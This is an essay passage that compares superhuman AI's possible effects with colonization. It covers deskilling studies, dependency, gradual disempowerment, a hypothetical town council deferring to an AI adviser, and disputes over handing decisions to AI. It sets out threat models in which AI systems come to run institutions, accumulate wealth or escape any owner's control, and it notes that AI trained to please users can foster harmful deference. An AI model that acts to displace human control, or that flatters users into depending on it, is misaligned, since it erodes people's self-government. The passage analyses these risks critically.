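AI is more likely to hurt people by changing their rank among other people. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, studied software that highlights possible polyps, small growths in the bowel, while a doctor examines it with a camera. Doctors who had done no more than 1,000 of these examinations found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 39.5 per cent of examinations with the software and 31.9 per cent without it. Experienced doctors did no better with it. A tool that helps only beginners weakens experienced workers' claim to seniority, much as the mission's axes weakened older Yir Yoront men's claim to it.

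AI systems could also become people's bosses. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, quotes Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, as saying in 2024 that AI systems would lead research groups and that "they'll be ordering humans or other AI systems around". Scientists who took orders from such a system would also be taking them from the company that owned it, so they could still feel humiliated by other people.

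The best objection is that rank is relative. If machines surpass everyone, people can still compare themselves with each other, as chess and Go players do, so a whole society is unlikely to lose status at once. But if skill earned little, people might be ranked more by wealth, family and access to the best AI, which nobody can improve by practising.

### Loss of competence

In the historical cases, new tools seldom made people less competent, because using them still took skill. An Arctic hunter with a rifle, for example, still had to find the seal. Skills and languages were in danger when people stopped using them and the last teachers grew old, which is why the Māori language nests needed fluent grandparents to teach children. AI, unlike a rifle, can do a whole task, so its users may stop practising and then lack the skill when the system is unavailable or wrong.

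The best-known evidence comes from Poland. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 doctors at four centres that introduced polyp-detecting software in late 2021. Each doctor had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres used the software only on some days, so the researchers could still observe the doctors' unaided work. In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4 per cent in 648 unaided examinations.

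The drop remained after the researchers allowed for patients' age and sex. But they compared two periods and did not assign doctors to AI at random. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that seasonal changes or a different mix of patients could explain the result. The doctors had nearly 28 years' experience on average, so they are unlikely to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like. If the effect is real, they may have searched less carefully because they had grown used to a marker on the screen, a bad habit that would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

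The 13 Norwegian doctors in Pedersen and colleagues' study showed no such loss. They performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations at the start and 27.2 per cent at the end. The rate for less experienced doctors rose from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent, but the gain disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences such as patients' age. The margin of error is wide enough to include a modest loss of skill, though probably not one as large as the Polish estimate. But the experienced Norwegians had gained nothing from the software, so they may never have relied on it.

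Experiments with chatbots also conflict. For *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) asked people online to solve fraction problems. Some had an AI assistant that already had the answers, but the researchers removed it without warning before the last three problems. In the first experiment, people who had used the assistant solved fewer of those three than people who had worked alone throughout (57 per cent compared with 74 per cent), and skipped more.

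The researchers had accidentally excluded more weak participants from the group working alone, which may have exaggerated the gap. They corrected this in a second experiment with 585 people, and the gap shrank. People who had been given the assistant solved 71 per cent of the problems, while those who had worked alone solved 77 per cent. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. Most people with the assistant had asked it for answers, and they solved 65 per cent. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who had worked alone.

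Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that access to AI helped students learn. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it, and let a randomly chosen group use AI. On a test without AI, that group scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, and a week later it was still 3.9 points ahead. Most of the students who used AI had it explain things, and only 9 per cent mainly had it do the work for them. These students' first essays got higher marks, but the essays they wrote a week later without AI did not.

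Programmers who delegated their work to AI learned less too. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 software developers. Those who learned with AI scored 17 per cent lower on a later unaided test, and those who had delegated to it did worst. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cautions that people in such experiments chose how to use the AI, so the ones who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn. These habits may be open to influence, though. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, feedback meant to make participants reflect on their learning led them to delegate less to an assistant, while a reward had no detectable effect.

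These experiments lasted minutes or weeks, so they provide little evidence about people who have used AI since childhood. Not every lost skill is a reason to worry, either. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who's in Charge?* that people who can no longer navigate by the stars are no less able to live as they wish if they have satellite navigation. That is right about skills whose only purpose is to get a result. But people need some skills, such as reading closely and following an argument, to judge whether a system is giving them what they want. If they lost those, they could not easily tell that anything was wrong.

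### Dependency and what a job provides besides pay

Dependency was most damaging where one supplier set the terms and people had little to bargain with. The Crow depended on rations that officials could withhold, and the Yir Yoront depended on missionaries who gave axes only to people they judged deserving. The payments to the Eastern Cherokee had no such conditions, and they did far more good than harm.

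Superhuman AI could put most of humanity in that position. If nobody will pay for human work, people will need another income, most likely from governments that tax or own AI companies. A government funded by its citizens' taxes needs them to be productive and reasonably cooperative. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that a government that handed out wealth made by AI would no longer need this. Its citizens would depend on it for nearly everything, which would give it economic leverage over them.

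No country supports its people this way yet, so the closest evidence comes from studies of unemployment. In the early 1930s the social psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed and left most families without work. People had far more free time, but library borrowing fell by about half. Jahoda later argued that a job provides five things besides pay: a structure for the day, contact with people outside the family, a part in a shared purpose, social status, and regular activity. An income from AI profits would not by itself provide any of these.

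The people of Marienthal were also very poor, so their apathy may have come from poverty as much as from idleness. In a study published in 2022, Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues separated the effects of work and money in an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. They gave some people paid work, others the same money without work, and the rest neither. Work improved psychological well-being much more than money alone did, and 66 per cent of the workers were willing to keep working for a while without pay. This is good evidence for HackerNoon's claim that a monthly cheque does not restore dignity. But refugees in a camp have unusually little else to do, and people in a prosperous town might find the same benefits elsewhere.

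Schools, congregations, choirs and sports teams already provide most of what Jahoda listed, and many jobs provide it poorly. Jahoda replied that few other institutions make people turn up every day whether they feel like it or not. Marienthal also suggests that company is not enough, because almost everyone there had lost their work together and so had company.

### Purpose when nobody needs the work

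John Danaher and Nick Bostrom argue that people could live well without being useful. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), Danaher accepts that important results, such as cures for diseases, may come from machines rather than human effort. But he thinks the value of an achievement lies partly in its difficulty and the skill it takes. Someone who takes a helicopter to a summit has not achieved what a climber has, even though both reach the top. Danaher therefore imagines people organizing their lives around games in a broad sense, meaning activities whose rules make a goal hard to reach and where little is at stake if they fail. Players can still develop skill, form friendships and learn to be fair and brave.

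In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom considers a more extreme world, where even exercise, shopping and much of bringing up children lose their practical point because a machine could produce the same result more easily. He argues that such a life could still contain great pleasure and rich experience, neither of which needs a further purpose. Some purposes would also survive because they involve particular people. If a widow promised her husband that she would tend his grave herself, no robot could keep the promise for her. If a friend wants you at her wedding, a more amusing guest can't take your place. People can therefore give each other things to do that no machine can do for them.

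The Siane example supports this argument. Siane men used the time that steel axes saved them to hold bigger weddings, and a stranger with better tools could not have taken the place of the bride's clan. Counting coup also worked somewhat like one of Danaher's games, because warriors chose to touch an armed enemy when shooting him from a distance would have been easier.

Still, these activities had serious consequences. A Siane man who didn't contribute to marriage payments lost standing and allies, whereas usually no one minds if someone gives up a hobby. Danaher and Bostrom show that people can have a purpose without being economically useful, but not that a whole society would find new purposes before it became demoralized. People would also need the freedom to set up their own institutions and decide what counts as doing well, and the Crow lost much of that freedom on the reservation.

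### Gradual disempowerment

Colonial governments took control of people's lives by force and law. Kulveit and colleagues describe how humanity might lose control without anybody seizing it. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems have always needed people to do the work. A ruler who let the whole population starve would have no soldiers or taxpayers left. If AI can do the work, these systems no longer need people, and people also find it harder to influence them deliberately.

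Workers have received about 60 per cent of US national output for over a century, which is why businesses mostly make things that ordinary people want. A company that insists on human oversight may lose customers to faster rivals that let AI decide. Students and employers may also stop investing in human skills before AI can fully replace them, because they expect it to. People could grow richer in absolute terms while having less and less say over what the economy produces. In a worse case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy.

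Ideas have also needed people to pass them on, so an idea that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves without that limit. Kulveit and colleagues make their own comparison with the Indigenous cultures of North America, which they describe as in some ways livelier than ever, with artists using new tools and digital media, but marginal within the countries around them. Their comparison is much better than HackerNoon's because it concerns living peoples and a loss of influence, not of spirit. It also fits the Māori, who revived their language but could not stop Parliament from abolishing their health authority.

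Governments need people to pay taxes and to work as officials and police, and any of these people can refuse to cooperate. A state that automated its police and got its tax revenue from AI would be less constrained. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to governments that live on oil money and can ignore their citizens. Elections might continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law was.

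Using one system to repair another could make matters worse. For example, if the state supports people who lose their wages, this solves an economic problem but makes them more dependent on a state that needs them less. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

Their argument about incentives does not fit some existing governments. Norway has had a large oil income for decades and is still a democracy, probably because it already was one when it found the oil. The Eastern Cherokee government gets much of its money from a casino, and tribal members can still vote out their council. These cases suggest that established institutions can withstand a change in where a government's money comes from, although people still staff both governments.

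A stronger objection is that AI could also make citizens more powerful. Shareholders control managers who know far more than they do, and an AI adviser could explain a thousand-page bill to any voter who asked. But the adviser would have to be loyal to the voter, and the voter would need some way to act on the advice.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In October 2026 Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard that the AI industry had a "silent consensus" that machines would replace humans as the driving force of society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people shared this view because they thought it inevitable, not good. Ball urged his listeners to reject the consensus. He later published the lecture as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (2026),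 which gives his own views and not necessarily his employer's.

*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes someone at a large AI company who expected AI to rule humanity permanently. He did not want this, but saw no other option once superintelligence existed. One conversation cannot show how common this view is. If it is widespread, it could help bring about permanent AI rule, because people rarely resist what they think is inevitable.

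On 25 November Mills reported in Axios, citing unnamed sources, that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reasoned that once AI could prevent disasters or cure diseases better than people, more people would die if humans kept control. Amodei had said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, though he had also said people should stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

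Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he said Axios had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. He wrote that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimate government or self-determination. He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control for commercial and political advantage without changing what they built. Axios stood by its report.

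The companies' stated positions are closer than the quarrel suggests. They all say that people should govern, and they all sell systems that take over human work. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Greg Brockman published on 30 November, goes further by calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Unlike a rule about who makes decisions, such a limit might prevent machines from outclassing people so completely.

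Amodei's distinction is sensible, but it may be hard to maintain, because much of governing consists of tasks such as drafting budgets and planning police patrols. Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026) summarizes an essay by the law professor Thomas A. Smith on how people could lose control one task at a time. If a machine's advice is reliably better than an official's own judgement, following it is often rational, but after a whole career of doing so, the official may be unable to do anything else. Telling people to be braver or to think for themselves would not help, because each decision to follow the advice was sound.

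### Deferring to chatbots

Some people already let chatbots make personal decisions for them. Sharma and colleagues used an automated tool to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Most of the study's lead researchers work at Anthropic or on gradual disempowerment. They looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgements, or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

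In some rare cases, users asked the AI for the exact wording of romantic messages, sent them, and came back for the next one. A few called the AI "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Some who sent AI-written messages later regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me".

Users tended to rate conversations with moderate or severe risks more highly than others, so a company that trains its AI to please users could make the problem worse. Among rated conversations, the share with these risks also seemed to grow between late 2024 and late 2025. But the kinds of people who submitted ratings may have changed, and the researchers could not identify the cause.

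The study mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what someone did next. It also concerned individuals, who can lose control of their private lives while their town or country still governs itself. People could also remain confident and well informed but no longer direct their institutions.

### Illustration: a town that follows its AI adviser

In a hypothetical town of 9,000 people, the council starts asking an AI system for advice on schools, policing and health. At first the councillors treat its recommendations as one opinion among several. The recommendations work well, so the council requires officials to explain in writing whenever they depart from them. After five years, officials rarely depart from them. After ten, the officials who knew how to plan a school budget or a police rota have retired, and the town has not replaced them. The council still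 meets every month but has not rejected a recommendation for six years.

An inspector could score the town on Chandler and Lalonde's six original markers, adapted from First Nations to an ordinary town.

| Marker | What the inspector finds | Score | Who decides in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-government | An elected council with full legal powers | 1 | Mostly the AI adviser |
| Land | The town has secure title to its land | 1 | The council |
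| Education | The town runs its own school | 1 | The AI adviser |
| Health services | The town pays for a clinic with permanent staff | 1 | The AI adviser |
| Cultural facilities | A hall and a small museum | 1 | Residents |
| Police and fire services | Both under local control | 1 | The AI adviser, for policing |

The town scores six out of six, the same as the British Columbia bands that had no youth suicides, yet it no longer makes its own decisions about schools, policing or health. If young people in British Columbia were helped by local jobs and familiar staff, the town's teenagers would still have that benefit, but they would have lost most of it if the help came from seeing their own community shape its future. The British Columbia figures cannot show which of these mattered, because the markers recorded who was formally in charge, not how decisions were made.

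A council that freely takes good advice, such as an engineer's advice about a bridge, still governs itself, but this council could not easily refuse advice. The lawyer Arthur Sidney argues, in a paper summarized in Legal Theory Blog's *Sidney on Who Can Stop the Machine?* (2026), that people have meaningful control only if they have the relevant information, the authority to act and the practical means to intervene, and keep all three as systems and suppliers change. The councillors have the authority but no longer the means. The people of Edward River were in a similar position with their outside managers.

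Inspectors would do better to ask when the council last overruled the adviser, whether it could switch to another one, and whether the school could run for a month with the system turned off. The council could stay able to pass such an inspection by drafting one budget in four without the AI. That budget would probably be worse than the others, and the councillors would have to persuade voters that it was worthwhile.

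## How AI differs from a colonizing society

The assumed future leaves out much of what hurt colonized peoples most. Superhuman AI would not bring smallpox or gonorrhoea, no settlers would arrive wanting people's farms, and everyone would still have food, housing and medical care. Infection explains most of the historical population declines, including the one in Melanesia that Rivers blamed on low spirits. Without new diseases, there is little reason to expect humanity to dwindle in the same way, but their absence gives much less reason to rule out despair.

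### Land for data centres

AI does need some land for its data centres, which also use a great deal of water and electricity. Developers want to build some of them beside Indigenous territory, including one on the boundary of the Tonawanda Seneca Nation's reservation in western New York. Global Justice Ecology Project's *Stop the STAMP Data Center on Seneca Land* (2026) reprints the Nation's account. The Nation and the Sierra Club sued the county development agency in July 2025, and the agency withdrew its approvals in September. The developer then proposed a complex more than twice as large. The Nation and its allies submitted over 17 hours of testimony and 3,500 written comments in response, and by November 2026 they had delayed the project but not stopped it. The chiefs rely on the 1794 Treaty of Canandaigua, which Red Jacket also cited when he refused to sell Seneca land.

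The Saint Regis Mohawk Tribal Council has also opposed large data centres on or near its territory (Rickert, 2026, *Saint Regis Mohawk Tribe Opposes Hyperscale Data Center Development Near Akwesasne*). But some Indigenous communities have welcomed such projects for the income (Gabay, 2026, *Data centers are booming. Indigenous leaders want help protecting their lands*). Their position is more like that of the Eastern Cherokee with their casino. The comparison with colonization is still weaker for most of humanity because their land is not being seized, unless AI-run businesses eventually outbid people for land, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

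### A machine made from human writing

People build AI systems and can therefore decide, at least partly, what those systems will do, whereas no Aboriginal group could decide what British settlers would value. People also train language models on a vast amount of human writing, so a model can discuss someone's religion or family in terms that person recognizes. *Artificial intelligence* (Cearns, 2026), an encyclopedia entry on the anthropology of AI, treats AI as a cultural product shaped by human choices. Kissinger's comparison to Incas facing an incomprehensible power is therefore less apt, although a system can speak fluently and still reach its decisions in ways nobody can follow.

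Familiarity with a culture does not guarantee good treatment. Many missionaries spoke local languages well and still suppressed local ceremonies. Some peoples also have far less writing for a model to learn from. The essay *Is there a looming Cultural Omnicide?* quotes the Lebanese technologist Ayah Bdeir as saying that "the Arab world is not in the training data". That exaggerates the problem for Arabic, which has hundreds of millions of speakers, but it is close to the truth for a language with hardly any books. To its speakers, AI may seem like one more institution that outsiders designed.

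Developers could also build AI to help people keep control and revive what they have lost. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, collected hundreds of hours of Māori speech from volunteers and used the recordings to build its own speech-recognition system. Similar tools could help languages whose last fluent speakers are old. But software can't supply the other things that helped the Seneca and the Māori recover, such as land and legal standing.

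### Falling behind together, with some warning

If AI surpassed everyone at once, no nation or class would have grounds to despise another for being left behind. Parents would also have no group of more successful people to hold up as a model. This should spare humanity much of the humiliation that Robbins described among the Urapmin.

People today also have more wealth than most colonized peoples had, and some time to prepare. The Crow used the roughly 25 years between Plenty Coups's dream and the end of the buffalo to build an alliance that probably helped them keep part of their land. Rich countries could experiment now with public ownership of AI or with schools that limit its use, while people still run both AI and schools.

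It may be hard to tell when it is too late to prepare. Scholars who had advised astronomers on the search for alien life wrote in ICT, a Native American news outlet, that they see first contact "less as an event and more as a long process". If people hand over their work and decisions to AI one task at a time, the change will have no clear date.

### What colonized peoples could still do

The colonizers' advantage in knowledge was only a head start, and colonized peoples could learn what their rulers knew, as Robert Yellowtail did with American law and Māui Pōmare with medicine. Under superhuman AI, someone who had studied law for thirty years would still be a worse lawyer than an AI system anyone could consult.

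Colonizers also needed the people they ruled. In The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung*, the historian Quinn Slobodian explains that empires usually governed cheaply, through local rulers and middlemen called compradors. Trade was unequal but went both ways. An empire that depends on local chiefs has to offer them something, and a mine owner loses money if the miners starve. Where settlers wanted land more than labour, as in much of Australia and North America, Indigenous people had less to bargain with. Superhuman AI would be more like the settlers than the traders, because the AI and its owners might not need human work. Of all the differences, this one most strengthens the comparison with colonization, because people would lose both their wages and the bargaining power that comes from being able to refuse work.

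The colonized could also appeal to courts, treaties and public conscience, though these appeals often failed. In 1923 the Cayuga chief Deskaheh travelled to Geneva to ask the League of Nations to support Haudenosaunee self-government, and the League never heard his case. Yet the Treaty of Waitangi became useful to Māori more than a century after it was signed, and in July 2026 Indigenous leaders could still take their complaints about data centres to the United Nations. Humanity as a whole would have no third party to appeal to. If AI also ran the courts and armies, people could appeal only to the AI itself, and the outcome would depend on the values its makers had trained into it.

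A worldwide change caused by AI would leave few refuges like the Melanesian districts that kept Europeans out. It might also come too fast for institutions to adapt, since the Seneca and the Māori needed generations to rebuild theirs.

The change might also be permanent. Slobodian notes that most colonies became independent after the Second World War, and that only seventeen territories are still officially "non-self-governing". European empires ended partly because their rulers grew weaker or lost the will to hold on, and an AI that kept improving might do neither. Permanence would not be entirely new, however, since the settlers never left in the case of the Seneca and the Yir Yoront. Of these differences, permanence is the hardest to judge in advance.

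### Who owns the AI?

For now, AI is property. In his 2026 encyclical, a formal letter on Catholic teaching, Pope Leo XIV writes that large companies, rather than states, often control data, infrastructure and computing power, and that these companies "effectively set the conditions for access" (quoted in Fides News Agency's *“Magnifica humanitas” and the risk of the digital age*). *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026), a paper on organizations that use AI models they do not own, treats this unequal access as a lasting condition that competition will not quickly remove.

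If a few firms or governments still owned the most capable systems once AI became superhuman, the divide would again be between groups of people, as it was under colonialism. The owners would control machines that everyone else depended on, so humanity would not have fallen behind together. They could attach conditions to people's income, as officials did to Crow rations, and their wealth would be as visible as outsiders' salaries are in a small Nunavut town.

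Slobodian objects that ownership is already wider than comparisons to empire suggest. More than half of Americans have a stake in the big technology companies through shares, pensions or retirement accounts, so they profit from the data they give away. He suggests calling such users "digital creoles", after colonial populations who belonged partly to both sides. He limits this point to rich countries, where it is a useful correction, but it shows only that many people get some of the money. The richest tenth of American households own most household-owned shares, and Slobodian himself points out that special classes of stock often keep other investors from changing how a company behaves.

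Concentrated ownership makes AI more like colonialism, but it also gives people someone to hold responsible. Voters can tax human owners, courts can order them to pay damages, and employees can refuse to cooperate, at least while the owners need employees. Wider ownership would remove more of the danger. The Eastern Cherokee's casino, for example, gave them some control as well as income. An AI that nobody controlled would have no owner who could humiliate people, but these remedies would not work against it.

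### Does AI already extend colonial relations?

Decolonial scholars study how colonial relations outlast formal empires, and many of them think AI already continues those relations. In *AI's Colonial Reckoning*, Couldry and Mejias (2026) reduce colonialism to two principles: elites seize assets around the world, and a way of thinking justifies the seizure. They see both in the AI industry, which treats almost everything artists and writers produce as free training material and consumes land and natural resources. Cearns describes the related argument that companies treat data as colonizers treated land, as if it belonged to nobody.

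In *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge*, Hill (2026) reports that the Māori technologist Amber Craig compares the AI industry's habits to the Doctrine of Discovery, under which European powers claimed lands where other people already lived. Craig regards information as a living treasure that people look after rather than own, and wants Māori to keep control of their data. The title of Hēmi Whaanga's *AI: A New (R)Evolution or the New Colonizer for Indigenous Peoples?* comes from a question that Rangi Matamua put to a gathering of Māori experts. Whaanga, a Māori scholar, fears that AI could speed up the loss of languages, and with them a people's history and power. But he also thinks it could serve Indigenous knowledge if Indigenous people help to set the rules.

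Slobodian would keep "colonialism" only as a loose metaphor. He argues that people under colonial rule could hardly overlook it, whereas most users never notice that their data is being collected. Users also get real pleasure and free time from their devices. He sees the data collection as ordinary capitalism. Couldry and Mejias agree that capitalism still orders the world, but reply that colonial history explains how capitalism reached its present stage.

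Copying data also differs from taking land because people can still use what was copied. A community whose songs a company has copied can still sing them, but it loses control over who else uses them and who earns money from them, which is Craig's complaint. The word "colonial" fits best when a people that was colonized loses control again, and worst when a prosperous user accepts terms without reading them.

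In HackerNoon's version, the colonizer is a machine that outclasses all of humanity, while these critics see the colonizers as some people using machines to take from others. Their argument would hold even if AI never became superhuman and nobody felt outdone. It agrees with the historical evidence that losing control does more harm than encountering greater skill.

It also leads to practical demands. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes how First Nations in Canada have asserted rights over their own data since 1998, under principles of ownership, control, access and possession. *AI Governance Shaped by Indigenous Peoples* (Park, 2026) calls for putting Indigenous peoples at the centre of AI governance. The critics can make such demands without rejecting the technology. *Empire Amplifier* (2026) explains that decolonial computing aims at self-determination and can combine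 Indigenous and Western knowledge, much as the Alaskan hunters Sahlins described combined snowmobiles with sharing meat.

### Using Indigenous suffering as a parable

Some scholars object to the comparison itself. In *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene* (2018), the Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Whyte writes about climate change, but his argument also applies to AI. Whyte argues that stories of a coming catastrophe can erase peoples who have already lived through ecological collapse, forced relocation and the breakup of their cultures. Many of his ancestors would have seen the present as a dystopia. A warning that AI might do to "us" what colonists did to Native people assumes that "we" are not Native. Slobodian quotes an example from the writer Shoshana Zuboff, who said of internet users, "We are the native peoples now."

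The parable can also revive an old ranking of societies by intelligence. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on the risks of superintelligence, moves from humans outcompeting less intelligent animals straight to the British colonization of Australia. The essay attributes the British advantage to technology and organization rather than intelligence, which makes colonization a poor precedent for superintelligence. Aboriginal people were as intelligent as the settlers, so their defeat shows the effects of guns, numbers and disease, not of greater intelligence.

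The scholars who advised the astronomers searching for alien life objected to this ranking in 2018. In *Indigenous Studies Working Group Statement*, Atalay, Lempert and colleagues (2021) argue that no society can objectively be called more "advanced" than another, and that excellence in one thing does not imply excellence in others. AI researchers could answer that superhuman AI would, by definition, be better than humans at nearly everything. That is a fair point about AI, but it does not make it more accurate to describe colonizing societies as more advanced than the ones they colonized.

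An interview in Scientific American's *Cultural Bias Distorts the Search for Alien Life* raises another objection, citing Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang's essay "Decolonization Is Not a Metaphor". If decolonization means undoing actual colonization, loosely calling internet users colonized distracts from demands such as the Lakota claim to the Black Hills. Because a better privacy law would not return any land, the objection applies to Couldry and Mejias as well as to HackerNoon.

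None of this makes it wrong to learn from the history. People study the Black Death to prepare for epidemics, and this isn't considered an insult to medieval Europeans. But the Seneca, unlike medieval Europeans, have unsettled claims, and were in a dispute over their treaty rights in November 2026. A writer who uses the Seneca's past as a warning owes readers an accurate account of it, including the recoveries and the unsettled claims.

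### Aristocrats, retired people and oil states

Some optimists about AI prefer comparisons to groups that lost power or stopped working without being conquered, because people in those groups often lived well.

| Group | Who overtook them or does the work | What they can still offer | Say over government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonized peoples | A more powerful society | Labour, trade, alliance or land | Usually lost |
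| European aristocrats | Industrialists and professionals | Land, capital and connections | Shrank over generations |
| Retired people | Younger workers | Votes, savings and help within families | Kept |
| Citizens of Gulf oil states | Largely foreign workers | Little that the state needs for revenue | Limited |
| People alongside superhuman AI | AI systems | Perhaps only what they own | Depends on who controls the AI |

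British aristocrats lost wealth and power slowly. From the 1870s cheap American grain reduced their income from rents, and in 1911 Parliament ended the House of Lords' power to permanently block most laws. Many families stayed rich, and most other people were better off. Their history shows that a group can lose relative power without becoming poor or despairing. But an earl's son could become a banker or an engineer, while no human could join the AI systems in the same way. Russian nobles lost their estates within months of the 1917 revolution, which shows how insecure wealth can be once its owners have lost political power.

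AI systems could also come to own most wealth lawfully. Suppose people owned 90 per cent of all wealth and earned 5 per cent a year on it, while AI systems owned the rest and earned 10 per cent. If both reinvested everything, the AI systems would own more than half after 48 years. People could prevent this by hiring AI to manage their investments equally well, or by passing laws that stop AI from owning property, though a ban would work only while people still made and enforced the laws.

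Retired people are a more hopeful example. Millions live on pensions and savings, and many are content although nobody needs their work. But they usually had working lives first, so their contentment is weak evidence about children who will never work. Pensions are also fairly safe because retired people vote, and because the workers who pay for them love their parents and expect to grow old themselves, whereas AI systems would not expect to become human.

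Citizens of oil states come closest to living on wealth that machines produce. Unlike Norway, the Gulf monarchies had no established democracy when they found oil. In Kuwait, foreigners make up roughly two-thirds of the population, and most working citizens have government jobs, which exist partly to share out the oil money. Citizens can live comfortably this way, but they have limited power over the state that pays them, and they could do little when Kuwait's emir suspended the elected parliament in 2024.

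Kuwaitis also keep status and control that people might lose under superhuman AI. They rank above the foreigners who do much of the work, and their government can send those workers home. Oil cannot give advice, draft a budget or run a ministry, so even if some citizens become idle, other people still have to govern.
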